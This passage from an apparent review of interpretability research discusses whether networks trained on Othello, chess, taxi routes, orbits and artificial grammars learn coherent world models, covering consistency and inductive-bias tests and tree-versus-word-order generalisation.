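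Allen-Zhu and Li imitated the word classes of real languages by replacing each token with a random choice from a set of interchangeable words. They used 300 words in three classes, with some words in more than one class. The network learned the grammar well and gave words of the same class similar vectors in its first layer. This shows how a network could discover something like nouns and verbs from their distribution alone, much as Elman's small recurrent network did in 1990.

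Zhao and colleagues also tested direct transfer to English. They fitted a linear probe to a network trained only on strings from the artificial English grammar, using more of those strings, and tested it on real Penn Treebank sentences. The probe's trees had an F1 score of 64.3, compared with 69.3 for a probe fitted on real sentences. Since neither the network nor the probe had learned anything about what real sentences mean, this score must come from word classes, word order and syntax.

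Arguing in the other direction, from these networks to language models trained on real text, is harder. Allen-Zhu and Li chose grammars with tidy levels and strict rules, and don't claim that their results hold for all context-free grammars. They made the grammars hard so that local cues would fail, whereas English has plenty of local cues, along with meaning and familiar phrases. A language model may be able to parse the way these networks seem to but rarely need to. The best sentences for detecting such a parser would be those where local cues mislead, though structural probes also make many of their mistakes on these sentences.

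## Tests of consistency, transfer and generalisation

If a network has learned the rules behind its data, it should still behave correctly when the cues it relied on in training no longer work. Researchers can test this without a probe, so the results don't depend on whether they labelled a disc "black" or "mine", but such tests reveal little about why a network fails.

The simplest test is whether a network's top prediction is legal, and it can be very easy to pass. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) give the example of a game in which two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. Any column that isn't full is a legal move. A program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the game makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

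### Same board, same continuations

Vafa and colleagues compare whole continuations instead of single moves. Two move lists that lead to the same position must allow exactly the same continuations, while lists that lead to different positions must differ in at least one continuation, which may be many moves long.

In Othello, for example, the sequences F5 D6 C3 D3 C4 and F5 D6 C4 D3 C3 lead to the same board, and White can then play B3, B5, F3, F4, G5 or G6. By contrast, F5 D6 C3 F4 and F5 F4 C3 D6 lead to different boards, and Black can play C5 only after the first sequence.

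The tests count a continuation as accepted if the network gives every move in it a probability of at least 1%. They produce three scores, each with a maximum of 1:

- Compression uses pairs of lists that reach the same board. A pair fails if the network accepts even one sampled continuation after one list but not after the other.
- Distinction recall uses pairs that reach different boards. It is the share of the continuations that really separate the two boards which the network also treats as separating them.
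- Distinction precision is the share of the continuations the network treats as separating the boards that really do so.

Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to the two original Othello networks and to networks they had trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan.

| Network | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
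| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Othello, random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Taxis, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Taxis, random routes | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The network trained on random Othello games passes the tests almost perfectly. This is compatible with the occasional illegal moves that Cao and colleagues found, because the tests ignore any move with a probability below 1%.

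The compression test is very strict. Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 continuations for each pair, and a single disagreement gives a score of zero. Each continuation can be dozens of steps long, so a score of 0.50 for random taxi routes is compatible with a low error rate per step. But the errors don't look random. The street map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from the network's routes contained streets with impossible directions and needed flyovers above other streets. A map reconstructed from correct routes with random errors added at the same rate was much closer to the real one.

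The zero for championship games is harder to interpret. That network learned to predict the moves people play, so it gives low probabilities to many legal moves. A poor but legal move might get 1.2% after one order of moves and 0.8% after another. The test counts this as a failure because it treats a difference in how likely a move is as a difference in whether it is legal. Even an ideal predictor of human play could fail this way, since the order of moves can reveal something about the players.

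### Forced detours

A second test avoids most of this problem. The network plays a game by always choosing its most likely move, but the researchers replace some of its moves with either a random legal move or the legal move to which the network assigns the lowest probability. The table shows the percentage of games that contained no illegal move.

| Moves replaced | Championship network, random move | Championship network, least likely move | Random-game network, random move | Random-game network, least likely move |
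|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1% | 66 | 70 | 99 | 98 |
| 10% | 5 | 1 | 97 | 99 |
| 25% | 1 | 1 | 97 | 96 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 99 | 97 |

At a rate of 1%, about 45% of 60-move games would contain at least one replacement. Since 34% of games failed with random replacements, roughly three quarters of the games with a replacement must have failed.

The championship network's perfect score without detours also overstates its reliability. On real championship games, its top prediction is illegal about 5% of the time. If those errors were independent, only about 4% of 60-move games would have none. The network seems to be reliable mainly on move sequences it would generate itself.

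In MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding*, Vafa suggests that random games help because they include "even the bad moves championship players wouldn’t make". That is plausible, but the random collection was also more than 100 times larger, so the experiment can't separate the effect of those moves from the effect of size.

### Learning something new about the board

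Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, set a different kind of test. They take a network that has learned to predict moves, train it briefly on a new task that depends only on the board, and check whether it generalises by board. They call this an inductive bias probe, though it doesn't read activations as the probes in earlier experiments do. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some ways of generalising over others when the data fit several. For Othello, the procedure is:

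1. Assign every board a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 move lists, each with the label of the board it leads to. (Fine-tuning means training an already trained network a little further.)
3. Record the labels that the copy predicts for other move lists.
4. Repeat this with 100 different sets of random labels.

There is no right label for a board missing from the 100 examples. The researchers therefore measure whether the predictions agree with one another:

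R-IB = P(same predicted label | same board)
D-IB = 1 − P(same predicted label | different boards)

R-IB and D-IB are rescaled so that 0 means uninformative and 1 means perfect. R-IB measures whether the network treats move lists that lead to the same board alike, and D-IB measures whether it treats move lists that lead to different boards differently. Both are necessary, because a network that gave every move list the same label would have a perfect R-IB and a D-IB of 0.

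The table compares networks that first learned to predict Othello moves with networks that started the new task with random weights. The last two columns show results for a separate task, predicting which player has more discs. RNNs and LSTMs are older recurrent designs, and the two versions of Mamba are more recent alternatives to the transformer.

| Network | R-IB, random start | R-IB, after Othello | D-IB, random start | D-IB, after Othello | More discs, random start (%) | More discs, after Othello (%) |
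|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.228 | 0.632 | 0.990 | 0.797 | 75.5 | 79.2 |
| LSTM | 0.438 | 0.563 | 0.681 | 0.610 | 78.6 | 90.1 |
| Transformer | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 | 75.4 | 95.6 |
| Mamba | 0.303 | 0.682 | 0.929 | 0.728 | 81.6 | 93.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 | 0.653 | 0.896 | 0.694 | 82.1 | 97.0 |

Learning Othello made the transformer no better at respecting the board and clearly worse at distinguishing between boards. The other four networks also became worse at distinguishing between boards, but they became better at respecting the board.

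Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks group together boards that have the same legal moves, since next-move training does not directly require them to tell such boards apart. For the transformer, D-IB was 0.458 for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and 0.625 for pairs with different legal moves. It was also lower for pairs with the same legal moves in the other four networks. The researchers also fine-tuned networks to output the whole board. The Mamba networks often got some squares wrong, but their boards frequently had exactly the right set of legal moves. The researchers write that a network often recovers "enough of" the board to find the legal moves.

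The transformer does seem to merge boards that have the same legal moves, but this can't explain much of its low score. Its D-IB is 0.624 overall and 0.625 for pairs with different legal moves, so pairs with the same legal moves must be rare in the test. Even without those pairs, the score is far below the 0.843 of the transformer that started from random weights. Boards with the same legal moves probably also have more discs in common, so a network that compared boards square by square might merge them too.

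### Does poor transfer mean there is no board?

A low score could mean that the network does not represent the board internally, or that it does but training never rewarded it for using that representation in this way.

Results on predicting who has more discs count against the first explanation. Learning Othello raised the transformer's accuracy on this task from 75.4% to 95.6%, and its accuracy on whether Black has more discs in the top or bottom half from 85.5% to 96.5%. Both answers depend on who owns each disc, so next-move training must have given the network useful information about the board. Edits to similar Othello networks also show that they use an encoded board to choose moves.

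Vafa and colleagues report that networks with better inductive bias scores transfer better to these tasks, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.97, but they give the correlations without a sign. Recalculating them from the published scores, using the paper's ratio R-IB / (1 − D-IB), gives correlations with accuracy of about −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96, so networks with a higher ratio did worse on the new tasks. This removes the main evidence that the scores predict useful transfer. It doesn't show that good scores are harmful, because one untrained RNN with an extreme ratio has a large influence on the recalculated figures.

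Learning random labels is also awkward for a network that encodes each square separately. A network with a direction for "D5 is mine" can easily learn a rule such as "label 1 if D5 is mine", which gives many different boards the same label. The test boards all come from reorderings of the same ten opening moves, so many are very similar. A network could therefore encode every board perfectly and still have a low D-IB after seeing 100 examples.

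This defence doesn't cover R-IB, however. A network that relied only on the board, even one square at a time, would always give the same label to two move orders that reach the same board. The transformer's R-IB was 0.703 with 100 examples and fell to 0.578 with 500, although its D-IB rose to 0.853. The fine-tuned network must therefore be using other information, such as traces of the move order.

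The results are consistent with a network that has a usable representation of the board but doesn't automatically rely on it when learning something new. A more direct test would be to edit that representation in a fine-tuned copy of the network and see whether the predicted label changes to match.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap in physics. A transformer trained on simulated planetary orbits predicted positions almost perfectly. But when they fine-tuned it to predict gravitational force, the formula that best described its answers was wrong and changed from one sample of solar systems to another. Learning the force law may again have helped little in training, because a planet's mass hardly affects its orbit around a much heavier star. But that can't be the full explanation, because the results were just as poor for pairs of bodies with similar masses.

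### Training on the board itself

Rewarding the network directly for getting the board right is one way to remove the doubt about incentives. *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL* (Walker and Lyons, 2026) does this with 10 million human chess games from Lichess. After every move, the network has to output the complete position as 75 labels, one for each of the 64 squares and 11 for other facts, such as whose turn it is and whether each side can still castle. A position counts as correct only if all 75 labels are right.

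Researchers compared a transformer with three recurrent designs: SLiCE, Mamba-3 and Gated DeltaNet. Unlike a transformer, a recurrent network can update its record of the board once per move, however long the game is.

All the networks trained on human games. Walker and Lyons then tested them on new human games and on games of random legal moves, which lead to positions that people rarely reach. In one version of the random test, they cut the games to the same lengths as the human ones. The table shows the percentage of positions that were completely correct for networks with about 8 million and 40 million parameters.

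| Network | Human games, 8 million | Random games, same lengths, 8 million | Human games, 40 million | Random games, same lengths, 40 million | Random games, full length, 40 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 74.4 | 39.1 | 99.96 | 97.4 | 72.9 |
| SLiCE | 96.6 | 74.7 | 99.95 | 96.6 | 73.5 |
| Mamba-3 | 98.1 | 81.6 | 99.99 | 99.0 | 81.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 99.1 | 88.4 | 99.96 | 98.7 | 61.2 |

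Among the smaller networks, the transformer is far behind the other designs. The larger networks perform about equally well on human games but still differ on random games. The large transformer tracked 99.6% of human games without error, compared with 76.6% of random games of the same lengths. Every move in the random games also appears somewhere in the training data, so unfamiliar moves can't explain the gap, but the positions in which those moves occur are unfamiliar.

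The drop on full-length random games is mostly due to their length. They average 328 single moves, while the human test games average 69. Some of the errors also don't involve the pieces. Gated DeltaNet had the whole board right in 87.4% of positions, compared with 81.3% for the transformer, but it often got the number of moves wrong.

The benchmark makes it less likely that human games alone caused the failure of the championship Othello network. A transformer trained directly on the position with enough human games learns to track even random play fairly well. The benchmark doesn't show what next-move training would achieve on the same data. Walker and Lyons trained each final network only once, so the small differences between the large networks may not be reliable.

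### Word order or tree

Researchers have put a similar question to networks trained on sentences: when two rules fit all the training data, which one does a network apply to new sentences? The usual task is to turn a statement into a question. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, give this example:

My walrus does move the dogs that do wait. → Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait?

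A word-order rule, "move the first auxiliary verb to the front", gives the right answer. So does a tree rule, "move the auxiliary verb of the main clause". The two rules differ on "My walrus who doesn't sing does move":

- Word-order rule: Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?
- Tree rule: Does my walrus who doesn't sing move?

The training questions never include a case where the rules disagree. The networks do see statements like the last one, but only in a separate copying task, so the sentence type isn't new to them. In the usual version of the test, the first word of the network's question shows which rule it followed.

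In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (2020), McCoy, Frank and Linzen ran this test and a similar one on verb tense. Building a tree into the network was the only design feature that consistently led it to follow the tree rule. Ordinary transformers at first did even worse than other designs. In *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021), the transformers' median score for choosing the first word required by the tree rule was 0.03%, and they overwhelmingly followed the word-order rule.

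Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, found that such studies had stopped training too early. Researchers usually stop once accuracy on familiar kinds of sentence stops improving. When Murty and colleagues trained for much longer, average accuracy rose from under 40% to between 80% and 90% on the new questions, and from under 50% to about 80% on the tense task. Most networks of medium depth eventually generalised, while very shallow and very deep ones rarely did.

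They also measured how closely each network's internal computation resembled building a sentence up along a tree. The trees that best matched the computation were close to the correct ones in all the networks, including those that never learned the tree rule. The networks that generalised best had the most tree-like computation. As with Othello boards, a network can contain something like the right structure and still not apply it to a new case.

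Longer training wasn't the only difference from the earlier studies. Murty and colleagues trained their networks to predict every word, including the words of the original statement, whereas earlier studies had trained networks only to produce the question. For the walrus example, which has 21 tokens, the two training losses are

every word: −Σ log p(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁), for i = 1 to 21
question only: the same sum, for i = 12 to 21.

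Ahuja and colleagues compared five training objectives on five tasks, and only predicting every word consistently led to the tree rule. This suggests that networks learn more about sentence structure when they are also trained to predict the statement. The comparison gives clearer evidence than the Othello results did that the training objective affects which structure a network reuses.

Ahuja and colleagues also removed attention heads from a single network and found some subnetworks that followed the tree rule and others that followed the word-order rule. Both kinds persisted throughout training, even when the whole network mostly followed one rule. The two kinds no longer coexisted when the researchers added training examples that fit only the tree rule. A network's overall answers may therefore not reveal that it has learned both rules.

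They explain the preference for trees by simplicity. For a grammar G and training data D,

log P(G | D) = log P(D | G) + log P(G) + constant.

The first term on the right rewards a grammar for fitting the data, and the second rewards it for being short. The tree grammar had the better total for most of the datasets. In the one case where a word-order grammar had the better total, the transformers failed to learn the tree rule. This is a correlation across a few datasets, but researchers can test whether it holds on others.

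The preference also depends on the training sentences. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) found that centre-embedded sentences make networks more likely to follow the tree rule. Networks trained on less varied data tended to memorise, and those trained on data of intermediate variety behaved unstably. In *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023), which used speech addressed to children, training on next-word prediction before question formation made transformers slightly less likely to follow the tree rule and LSTMs more likely to. So next-word prediction doesn't guarantee a preference for the tree rule outside the artificial datasets.

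Ordinary text also contains sentences that only the tree rule explains, so *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026) parsed Wikipedia articles and removed such sentences to create ambiguous training data in English, German, Russian and Japanese. A language model that follows the tree rule after training on ordinary text may have learned it from sentences that only that rule explains, without any built-in preference for trees.

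### What counts as a world model

Much of the disagreement about these results is over what a network must do to count as having a "world model" or "understanding" its subject.

Some researchers require only that the hidden state be decodable and that the network use it. *actually othello gpt has a linear emergent world*, a blog post, argues that because editing the representation changes the outputs predictably, "it’s telling us something real". On this view, the successful board edits are enough to show that something in the network functions as a board. Whether the network computes this board elegantly, or can use it for an unrelated task, is a separate question.

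Holders of this view can also point out that mistakes don't prove a lack of ability. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, note that sceptics often separate performance from competence, arguing that a network may give the right answers for the wrong reasons, but they write that the distinction "cuts both ways". People make errors because of limited memory or attention, and we don't conclude that they don't know their own language. A network might likewise have what a test is meant to detect and still fail it. Millière and Buckner warn, however, that such excuses need independent evidence, because otherwise any failure could be explained away.

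The other side requires a compact model that also works in new situations. Vafa and colleagues compare Johannes Kepler, who could predict where planets would be, with Isaac Newton, whose laws could also be applied to problems that Kepler's couldn't. They conclude that their orbit network had learned "piecemeal heuristics rather than a compact world model", and cite the 2024 report on heuristics in Othello-GPT as support. The taxi networks may be the best argument for this stricter standard, because someone told that a network had a model of Manhattan would expect it to cope with a detour. The network trained on shortest routes gave valid directions for 99% of trips, and a linear probe on its activations found the taxi's location 91% of the time. But when random turns replaced 10% of its directions, it completed only 8% of trips.

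The stricter tests apply different standards. The Othello network trained on random games nearly meets the 2024 definition, under which a network recovers a world if it accepts exactly the right continuations from every state. A similar transformer does poorly on the 2025 test, which requires learning new functions of the board. Neither test measures how compact the network's rules are.

Beckmann and Queloz accommodate both standards by dividing understanding into tiers. At the middle tier, which they call state-of-the-world understanding, a network tracks particular facts and how they change. The highest tier, principled understanding, requires a compact circuit that connects many facts, so the network no longer has to memorise them separately.

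In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) argues that a system understands a property of a target system if it has an internal model that follows real regularities, corresponds to the target in a stable way and supports reliable predictions. Its understanding is greater if the model captures those regularities more compactly and works in a wider range of conditions. Freeborn argues that deep learning systems often meet this standard, but that their understanding is usually "symbolically misaligned with the target system" (their internal variables don't match the natural ones), "not explicitly reductive" (they don't derive their predictions from a few basic principles) and "only weakly unifying" (they rely on many pieces that each work locally).

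Othello-GPT fits only part of that description. Its "mine" and "yours" directions match the natural variables of the game very well, but the rules that compute them look more fragmented. Where it falls on Freeborn's scale depends on whether the rules for different squares are copies of one another, which is still unsettled.
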